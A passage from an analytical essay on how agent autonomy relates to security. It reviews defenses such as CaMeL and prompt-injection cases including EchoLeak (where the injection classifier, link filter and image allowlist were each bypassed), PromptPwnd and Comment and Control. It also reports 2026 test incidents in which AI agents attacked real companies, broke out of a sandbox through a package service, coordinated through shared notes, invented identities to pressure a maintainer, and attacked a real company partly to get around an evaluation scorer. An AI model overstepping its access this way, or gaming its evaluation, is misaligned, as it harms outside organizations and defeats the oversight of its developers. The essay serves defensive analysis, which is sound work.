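Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. If the system asks for confirmation too often, users may start approving everything. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally express a requirement such as closing every incident ticket before the run ends. The paper's extension checks the whole program against such requirements before any tool runs.

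The planning model must also write code to handle results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that developers therefore have to document every tool's output format in advance, and describes this as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents do simulated office and personal tasks, such as making reservations, sending messages and paying bills. The data they read contains hidden attacks. Researchers count how many of the user's tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. The CaMeL paper claims, in a passage Willison quotes, that its system "effectively solves" the benchmark.

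Later reruns support the security claim much better than any claim about usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and on. With the policies off, CaMeL still keeps the planning model away from outside text. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the full benchmark.

| Rerun of CaMeL | Successful attacks | User tasks completed when not under attack |
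|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |

Both teams were presenting rival defenses and may have had less reason to tune CaMeL than its inventors did. Some of Garby and colleagues' attack runs failed to finish and are not in the table. The drop from about 33 completed tasks to 18 is more informative than the comparison between teams, because it comes from turning on the policies in the same system.

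Garby and colleagues also looked at why attacks fail in the banking tests, which pair 16 user tasks with nine attacks for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that the user's task would never include, such as a payment during a request to summarize recent spending. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already contains steps that could serve the attacker, so planning first offers no protection.

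Two attacks succeeded in the group of 97, both on the same task with policies off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file. The program was complete before the agent opened the file, but the file's contents determined which tools it ran. A human programmer could make the same mistake in a fixed pipeline.

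Only five attacks succeeded in 622 runs without policies, but this is weak evidence that the policies' drawbacks far outweigh their benefits. These attacks give the model new instructions, and planning in advance is best at stopping that kind of attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead. Against leading defenses for agents, these attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time, while attacks that gave new instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that defenses must keep trusted data apart from untrusted data, in addition to separating instructions from data.

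Strictly enforcing this separation prevents some legitimate work. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and the account number have to come from the file. A policy that forbids this makes the task impossible, and one that allows it also lets the agent pay a false bill that an attacker has put there. Garby and colleagues' own system, which lets the planning model approve such transfers of data in advance, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures were payments of this kind. Tags can't distinguish a false bill from a real one if both arrive by the same route, so someone has to check the bill against what the company ordered.

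CaMeL also uses far more tokens than an undefended agent. *CapLite* (2026), another rival, tested CaMeL with 15 small models and found that it used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 with no defense. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks.

The quality of the interpreter matters too. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates CaMeL as fully enforcing protection of both instructions and data flow. This is fair to the design, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in the software. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text could remove the value's untrusted tag.

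### When the plan needs many branches

AgentDojo suits advance planning because its tools return predictable results. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks that change more as the agent works. GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks with each defense the paper tested than it did with no defense.

Foerster and colleagues tried CaMeL's approach, without its policies, on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches, while those for computer use averaged 39.7. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's undefended performance with five attempts at each task, and about 28% with one.

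Each extra branch also gives outsiders another branch to try to trigger. They can't add an action to the plan, but they may be able to determine which branch runs by misleading the model that reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of double-checking that model's answers, and their attacks defeated both. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds restrictions on what each branch may do, but its agents complete fewer tasks than agents that look at the screen before every step. A programmer-written workflow with 40 branches would face the same problem if a model chose between them after reading a stranger's text.

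### What has to be fixed, and when

CaMeL fits badly on a ladder. Its planning model chooses the order of the steps by writing a program for the user's request, which the system then runs. This matches the sample code for Mitchell and colleagues' top rung, although CaMeL's restricted interpreter keeps it from meeting their definition of full autonomy. Yet outsiders have less power to add a step than they would with an ordinary multi-step agent, one rung lower, because the planning model chooses the steps before it reads anything they wrote.

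The model can also make its decisions as the task proceeds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which asks its planning model for one action at a time, as in an ordinary tool loop, but replaces untrusted results with variable names. The model can refer to a stranger's email without reading it. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a version of FIDES completed about as many tasks as the CaMeL version. It used nearly 30 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used about twice as many as that agent.

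Keeping untrusted text away from whatever chooses the steps therefore prevents that text from adding steps. This is easy when a programmer writes a fixed sequence, as long as no step contains an ordinary agent or runs code that a model wrote after reading untrusted text. A model that plans in advance has the same protection only if everything it reads while planning is trustworthy. That may not be the case, because users sometimes paste in text from a hostile website, and *PACE* (2026) considers systems whose planning model also sees descriptions written by attackers.

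The triage pipeline already has the right kind of control flow, and its remaining weakness is in its data flow. Its script could accept only categories on an approved list, and could pass the summary to the website as plain text instead of building it into a command. With these changes, a stranger could still get a bug mislabeled or a misleading comment posted, but could no longer use the token to change the code.

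## Fixed pipelines that leaked secrets or lost money

The triage pipeline is invented, but researchers have found real systems that resemble it. In most of the cases below, they showed that an attack would work, but no victims are known. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, however, lost more than $460 million in 2012 through software that contained no language model.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

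Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, disclosed a weakness in it called EchoLeak. The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' account, describes Copilot as a chatbot that retrieves material and then answers. An employee asked a question, the software searched the organization's data and added whatever looked relevant to the prompt, and the model wrote an answer that appeared on the employee's screen. The model controlled what the answer contained but apparently not the order of the steps. The point about the order is partly an inference, because Microsoft keeps the details of its retrieval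 software private.

Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and internal websites. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that it couldn't send email on its own. On Safin and Balta's scale it was therefore a read-only system, at level 3.

Only employees could question Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and the retrieval step might then copy that email into a prompt. Aim Labs made this more likely by sending one long email that covered many subjects an employee might ask about. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in the address of an image. As in the kind of leak described earlier, the employee's browser sent the secret to the attacker's server when it displayed Copilot's answer.

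Microsoft had three protections against this kind of leak. A classifier checked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the page could load images only from a list of approved sites. Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email as a request to its human recipient. The filter missed some link formats. A Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request, so the secret left through one of Microsoft's own servers.

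Nobody could have undone such a leak, and the victim would probably not have noticed it. The email also included an instruction never to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Aim Labs had a working version of the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before the public announcement. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10, which reflects how bad an attack could have been. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, as the "exclusively hosted service" tag in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* indicates.

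EchoLeak worked even with a person present. An employee had to ask Copilot a question and was there to read the answer, but the browser leaked the data by loading the image as soon as the answer appeared. A person who reads every output can't stop a leak that happens when the output is displayed.

Reddy and Gujral recommend a strict separation in the prompt between outside emails and internal documents. They accept that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. Ravia treats the separation as a matter of privilege, in which an email from outside the organization shouldn't be able to direct the model to internal data. This is close to the rule about privileges that David C passed on.

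### PromptPwnd

GitHub Actions runs a list of steps whenever something happens in a software project, such as a new bug report or a proposed code change. Maintainers use it to test and publish their software, so its jobs often hold valuable credentials. Many of these jobs now include an AI step.

In December 2025 the security company Aikido disclosed a pattern of weaknesses in these jobs. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows that copy a stranger's text into a prompt while giving the model powerful credentials and tools. The affected workflows used Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's AI Inference. The best-documented example is the workflow Google used to triage bug reports for Gemini CLI.

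Google's code set in advance the event that started the job, the prompt and the available commands. The model reviewed a bug report and chose among four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on a report. The job held a key for Google's Gemini models, a Google Cloud token, and a GitHub token that could read and change bug reports and proposed code changes. Anyone who could file a bug report could write part of the prompt.

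Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the project, using test credentials. It filed a report with hidden instructions, and the model wrote the credentials into the report's text, where any visitor could have read them had the project been public. Maintainers could have restored the text and replaced the keys, but they couldn't have reversed whatever a thief had already done with the old ones. Aikido never had access to Google's real credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido reporting it.

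The list has only four commands, and none of them looks dangerous on its own. Editing a bug report was enough to leak secrets because the credentials were available in the same place as the tool. If the job had held only a token for labels, an outsider with the same freedom could have done much less.

The other products had safer defaults. By default, Claude Code and Codex steps run only when someone with permission to change the project triggers them, although a maintainer can open them to everyone. With Codex, the maintainer would also have to relax a second setting. AI Inference makes an ordinary model call unless the maintainer connects it to tools.

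Daelman reports that the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths. Aikido sells a product that scans for the problem, so it has some reason to stress how widespread the problem is. Google's quick repair suggests that at least this instance was serious.

### "Comment and Control"

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a related attack, found with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

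In the Google case, the code again fixed when the model ran and which parts of a bug report went into its prompt, but the model decided what to do with them. The job held a Gemini key, and an outsider could write both the report and the comments under it. According to ThreatCluster, which republished Guan's account, the model posted the full key publicly. Google could cancel a key like this one but couldn't undo any usage a stranger had run up in the meantime. Like Aikido's case, this was a demonstration, and Google paid the researchers a $1,337 reward.

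Unlike a fixed pipeline, GitHub's Copilot Agent works out a code change and proposes it on its own after a maintainer assigns it a problem. GitHub had protected it with a filter on the information available to it, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall, but Guan bypassed all three.

*The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions*, a study by the security company Wiz, helps explain why these steps are hard to protect. It found that models are cautious with credentials that maintainers store in GitHub's secrets system, but less so with credential files that earlier steps create while a job runs. In one test, Gemini refused to post the contents of such a file in a new report and printed them in the job's log instead. In another setup, with detailed logging switched on, Claude recognized a file as sensitive only after reading it, when the secret was already in the log. Anyone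 can read the logs of a public project, so a secret can leak this way even if the developer has removed every tool for posting text.

Wiz also found that Codex and Claude Code steps could treat outside bots as trusted if maintainers had relaxed certain settings. OpenAI responded with a more precise setting, and Anthropic clarified its documentation. Wiz lists two of the three products in Guan's disclosure, the Gemini action and Claude Code Security Review, among the actions that rely entirely on the maintainer to check who can start them.

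One attack on a build pipeline, called Clinejection, seems to have gone beyond a controlled test. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the case by the security company Snyk. Instructions in a bug report compromised the release process through files that one job had saved for others to reuse, and made it possible to publish an unauthorized package. Withdrawing such a package doesn't repair machines that have already run it.

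### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital is the extreme case of a fixed pipeline, because code decided every step. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to stock exchanges without needing approval for any of them. It was permitted to trade on a very large scale, and handled about 1% of all US trading in listed shares. The orders it received were ordinary ones that came through other brokers, and no one had tampered with them.

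Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician didn't install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

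When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades, an average of almost 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Knight could cut the router off from the market, but it couldn't reverse completed trades on its own because each involved another party. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The trades also affected the prices other investors got, for better or worse, since they made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%. Knight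 later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under its market access rule.

Human oversight made Knight's loss larger. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't display the relevant limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system.

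The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the loss. It also criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

An agent in charge of the same router might have noticed that the orders were already complete, or it might have lost money through a different mistake. A few lines of code that checked the total would have been cheaper and more reliable than an agent. The programmer of the backup workflow described earlier had forgotten to write a check, whereas a programmer at Knight had written one that a colleague accidentally disabled two years after everyone had stopped using the function it protected.

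### When one step is an agent

A defender of the ladder could object that most of the GitHub cases aren't low-autonomy systems. The outer sequence is fixed: a report arrives, a job starts, the AI step runs and the job ends. But the AI step may be an agent with a shell, which picks its own commands. If we count the decisions inside that step, as in the earlier example with 41 decisions out of 47, the model may be making most of them.

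This objection is correct for many of the cases. An attack didn't depend on the model's freedom to choose its actions if it would still work when a single model call that returned one piece of text replaced the AI step and everything else, including the credentials and input, stayed the same.

EchoLeak passes this test easily, because the attack needed only one answer. The attack on Google's triage job mostly fails it, because the model had to issue a command that inserted the credentials into the bug report. If the model could only have returned text, and a script had posted that text unchanged, the model would have had no credentials to reveal. The attack would have worked only if the script built a command from the model's text, as the triage pipeline's script does.

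Wang and colleagues make almost the same distinction. In what they call a prompt-to-agent attack, a stranger's text reaches an agent, which then misuses its own tools. In a prompt-to-script attack, which needs no agent, the text influences the model's output, and ordinary code later acts on that output.

| System | Who chose the actions in the AI step | Does it count as a fixed pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
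| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Code; the model only wrote the answer | Yes |
| Google's triage job (PromptPwnd) | The model, from four commands | No |
| Claude Code and Codex steps open to strangers | The model, with tools for files and commands | No |
| GitHub's AI Inference, connected to tools | The model | No |
| A plain model call whose output goes into a script | Code | Yes |
| The Gemini and Claude review steps (Comment and Control) | The model, inside a fixed job | No |
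| GitHub's Copilot Agent (Comment and Control) | The model throughout | No; it is near the top of the ladder |
| Knight Capital's router | Code, with no model | Yes, but it is not evidence about models |

A product's label is little help in placing it on the ladder. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, presented EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no action from the victim. Ravia calls Copilot a chatbot. Under the ladder's definitions, Ravia's label fits better, unless Copilot's private code gives the model more control than outsiders can see.

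Only EchoLeak, the plain model call and Knight Capital remain as clear cases. Google's triage job even gives the ladder some support, since a model with less control over its actions could not have leaked the credentials the way Aikido demonstrated. But Google could also have protected the credentials by keeping them out of the job, without making the agent less autonomous. A reviewer who classified the job by its outer sequence would have put it near the bottom of the ladder and might not have looked for an agent inside.

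Even a plain model call can be harmless or disastrous, depending on the script. Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from OpenAI's Codex project, in which an AI step reads a new bug report and returns a list of labels, and a separate job attaches them. A stranger who influences the list through the bug report can get a report mislabeled, but the script does nothing else with the labels. The triage pipeline differs from this one mainly in how its script handles the model's output and in what its token allows.

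Some attacks change neither the sequence of steps nor the credentials. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attacks on real GitHub jobs in temporary test projects, with AI steps from four providers. One group of attacks manipulated the model's judgment. If a model's only task were to rate proposed code changes as safe or unsafe, a hostile contributor would need just one wrong rating to get a bad change past it. The harm would depend on what happened to changes rated safe and whether a person also reviewed them.

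### How many pipelines are exposed

Wiz found Anthropic's main Claude Code action in over 12,000 public workflows and Google's Gemini action in over 1,000. Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 public workflows that used a wider range of AI-related actions, identified through GitHub's marketplace or a keyword search. Their software traced text from strangers through each workflow to check whether it could reach an AI step and then something sensitive. It flagged 519 possible weaknesses, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable.

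That is about one weakness for every 27 workflows. The figure could be too low, because a high rate of confirmed alarms doesn't show how many weaknesses the software missed. It could also overstate the danger, since the researchers' definition of a weakness covers everything from unwanted labels to commands run on the machine. The 496 cases include both prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script attacks, so 496 is not a count of failures on the low rungs. The researchers reported 187 of the previously unknown weaknesses to maintainers first. They received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the reports.

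The same study suggests that few makers of these actions restrict who can use them. Of the 1,033 actions the researchers examined, 572 used a language model without an agent, 160 contained an agent, and the rest used no language model. Only 21 let maintainers specify which users could start the action.

These figures describe vulnerable workflows, not actual attacks. As with OWASP's incident data, nobody counts the systems that ran without harm. The published cases are also a skewed sample, because researchers tend to study popular products and companies that pay rewards for reported flaws, while firms may not disclose losses in private systems. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and the weakness found in it led to no known theft.

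The cases therefore don't show how often fixed pipelines do harm, or whether they do so more or less often than agents. Knight Capital alone is enough to refute the idea that a low rung rules out severe harm. But a survey of automated trading systems in July 2012, the month before Knight's router failed, would probably have counted it among those that worked.

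## Self-directed agents in sandboxes

Knight's router needed a live connection to the stock market, but many agents can work without a live connection to anything. The sandboxed coder can write and run code on a machine cut off from the outside world, and the danger it poses then depends mostly on whether the isolation holds. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers and testers disclosed that agents had reached real organizations from test environments. In most of these cases the environment wasn't isolated, so the agents didn't have to break out, though news coverage often grouped all the cases together.

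### Four conditions of containment

A sandbox contains an agent if four conditions hold throughout a run:

- The agent has no route to outside systems, either directly or through another service that has one.
- It can't find any useful credentials.
- Its state is disposable, so nothing it leaves behind reaches another run or another system.
- Someone checks its output before anyone relies on it.

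Under these conditions an agent can take hundreds of steps that nobody predicted, and even wreck its machine, without affecting anyone outside. The agent can take a wider range of actions than a fixed workflow in the same sandbox, but in both cases only the output leaves the machine.

The conditions depend on one another. A stolen password is useless without a route to the service that accepts it. But a route can be dangerous even if the sandbox contains no passwords, because people leave working passwords publicly on the internet.

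Even a perfect sandbox would leave the risk from the coder's output. When the programmer accepts the coder's change and runs it, the code has the programmer's permissions. A flawed change could delete customer data, and a hostile one, perhaps caused by instructions hidden in the project's files, could copy a password. Suppose the coder completes 1,000 tasks a day, one change in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer misses a fifth of the dangerous ones. A dangerous change then gets through every five days on average, whereas the sandbox in the earlier example failed once in five and a half years. These figures are invented, but they show how easily the review could matter more than the sandbox. A workflow that wrote code in a single model call would need the same review, although an agent can produce longer changes, which are harder to check.

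### Isolation that never existed

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, supplied the environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

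In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

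Anthropic classifies these incidents as failures of setup and operations more than of the models, which used an open connection and did not deliberately try to escape. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar case from its own tests with Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta had a case too, and quotes Irregular's statement that this was not a "sandbox escape".

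The companies may be simplifying what happened when they call it a "misconfiguration". A source told Axios that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how such tests should run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding with its partner. In CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular says it provided the access unintentionally, but also defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical for realistic tests. On either account, the agents had internet access from the start, so these cases can't show how well a working sandbox contains an agent.

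They do show what an agent may do with a gap that nobody knows about. Irregular's instructions included internal addresses where the models could find the simulated target. A script limited to those addresses would have failed and stopped, leaving the real company safe despite the open connection. Opus 4.7 also failed at first, but then looked for the target elsewhere.

The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually identified the company's system as real in its written reasoning in all four runs, but continued its attack. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

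### Internet access left on deliberately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of leading AI models. In late July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks, by testing seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

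Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented online identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. These people did what the fourth condition requires, checking an agent's output before relying on it, although they had never agreed to take part in a test.

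AISI's totals imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

All seven models worked as self-directed agents. If the other five had behaved like Mythos 5, about nine of their 44 runs would have included unsanctioned actions. The difference probably comes from something a ladder doesn't record, such as a model's capability or training. But the numbers are small and the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and public instructions that later agents found and used.

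Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, but this explains only part of the behavior, because agents also broke them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

No agent escaped from the sandbox that protected AISI's own systems. Since AISI reports that none tried, this is weak evidence that the sandbox would have stopped one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also treats the AISI runs separately from the tests with Irregular, because AISI gave the model internet access on purpose.

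### Isolation that agents got past

OpenAI's agents defeated working controls. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside.

In a technical report published that August, OpenAI describes how, starting on July 8, agents used flaws in this service, some previously unknown, to reach the internet. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had exposed publicly. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get into its production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories.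 Separately, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

All four conditions failed. The agents could get out of the sandbox indirectly through the package service. OpenAI had supplied a shared login for the service, and the agents found more credentials on the internet. They left one another notes in the service that remained after their runs ended. Other agents then used the credentials and techniques in those notes before anyone had checked them.

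Deleting the machines wouldn't have been enough to dispose of the agents' state. When OpenAI trained the research model that led the attack, agents could exchange notes and reach the internet through the service. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents running this model found a new way to exchange notes. Some of what they had learned may have survived in the model itself.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. To analyze the records, METR relied heavily on AI agents,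 which it warns were often unreliable. It also didn't set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so the details of the network controls come from OpenAI alone.

METR's findings complicate the classification slightly. OpenAI had isolated the agents from the internet, and they got past the controls. But the isolation between agents had a gap from the start, because the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, and agents could post messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages.

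Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for a narrow purpose. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked the company partly to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented.

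OpenAI could have stopped the activity earlier. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on May 26, and an internal team noticed disallowed access at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Like the 97 emails at Knight Capital, the alerts were of little use without someone who understood them and had the authority to stop the system.

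### Why containment failure depends on the agent

The earlier example gave the coder's sandbox a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, as if this were a property of the sandbox alone. That is reasonable for a fixed pipeline that makes the same few kinds of request on every run. If none of them finds a gap today, none will tomorrow unless the inputs or the sandbox change. An agent that can't finish its task may keep trying new things. If it makes k different attempts, and each has an independent chance g of finding a gap, then:

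chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − g)^k

If g is 1 in 10,000, a pipeline that makes three kinds of request has a 0.03% chance of finding a gap, while an agent that makes 300 different attempts has a 3% chance. Control-flow autonomy raises k, because the model can try things that no programmer wrote. Capability raises g, and a capable agent can also learn from each failure. NIST notes that the ability to run code gives agents many new opportunities to solve a test in unintended ways.

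OpenAI's data fit this account. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board as they did more reasoning on a task. An agent that solved its task quickly had less reason and less time to search for a way out.

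An outsider who can write a fixed pipeline's input can do the searching that the pipeline doesn't, as Aikido did when it attacked a copy of Google's triage job. When an agent is exposed to hostile input, its own search adds to the outsider's.

Agents that communicate can also turn one failure into many. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. An escape will usually involve just one agent if they can't communicate, but if they can, hundreds may follow. METR found that OpenAI's agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Communication may therefore make the first escape more likely too.

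This could reverse the earlier comparison, in which the coder became riskier than the triage pipeline once containment failed in more than 6 of every 10,000 destructive runs. If OpenAI launched fewer than 100,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were more than 70 in every 10,000. They all took part in one connected event, so that rate isn't a reliable forecast for the coder. But it shows that the assumed rate of 1 in 100,000 could be far too low for a capable agent.

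### Exceptional tests and missing totals

These agents and their tasks were unusual. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. The testers asked models to attack computer systems and had removed safeguards that are in the versions ordinary customers use.

Those safeguards could make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. For the 20,000 agents above, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of at least one escape from 18% to about 0.2%. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behavior it found. Both companies are judging their own products, so independent tests would be more convincing.

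However, removing the safeguards doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's models still had their normal safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards, took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the research model. OpenAI also found similar behavior in ordinary office work. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get internet access by attacking the package service. OpenAI had set an impossible task by accident, and a programmer could easily do the same with the sandboxed coder, for instance if a test fails because the coder's copy of the project lacks a file.

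It is harder to say how often agents behave this way, because developers publish few totals for runs without incidents.

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions against outside systems | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Tens of thousands | About 700 that joined the Hugging Face attack | Between 1 in 30 and 1 in 140 |

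The rates aren't comparable. Anthropic reviewed runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, but it doesn't say how many of those runs used the faulty environment or gave the model a reason to look outside it. AISI's agents had an open connection and a hard task, and some reused what others had left behind. All three totals also come from tests in which something went wrong. CyberScoop reports that Mythos behaved as intended in most of Irregular's thousands of tests, but gives no exact count. None of these figures covers ordinary coding agents in ordinary sandboxes, which might run for years without escaping.

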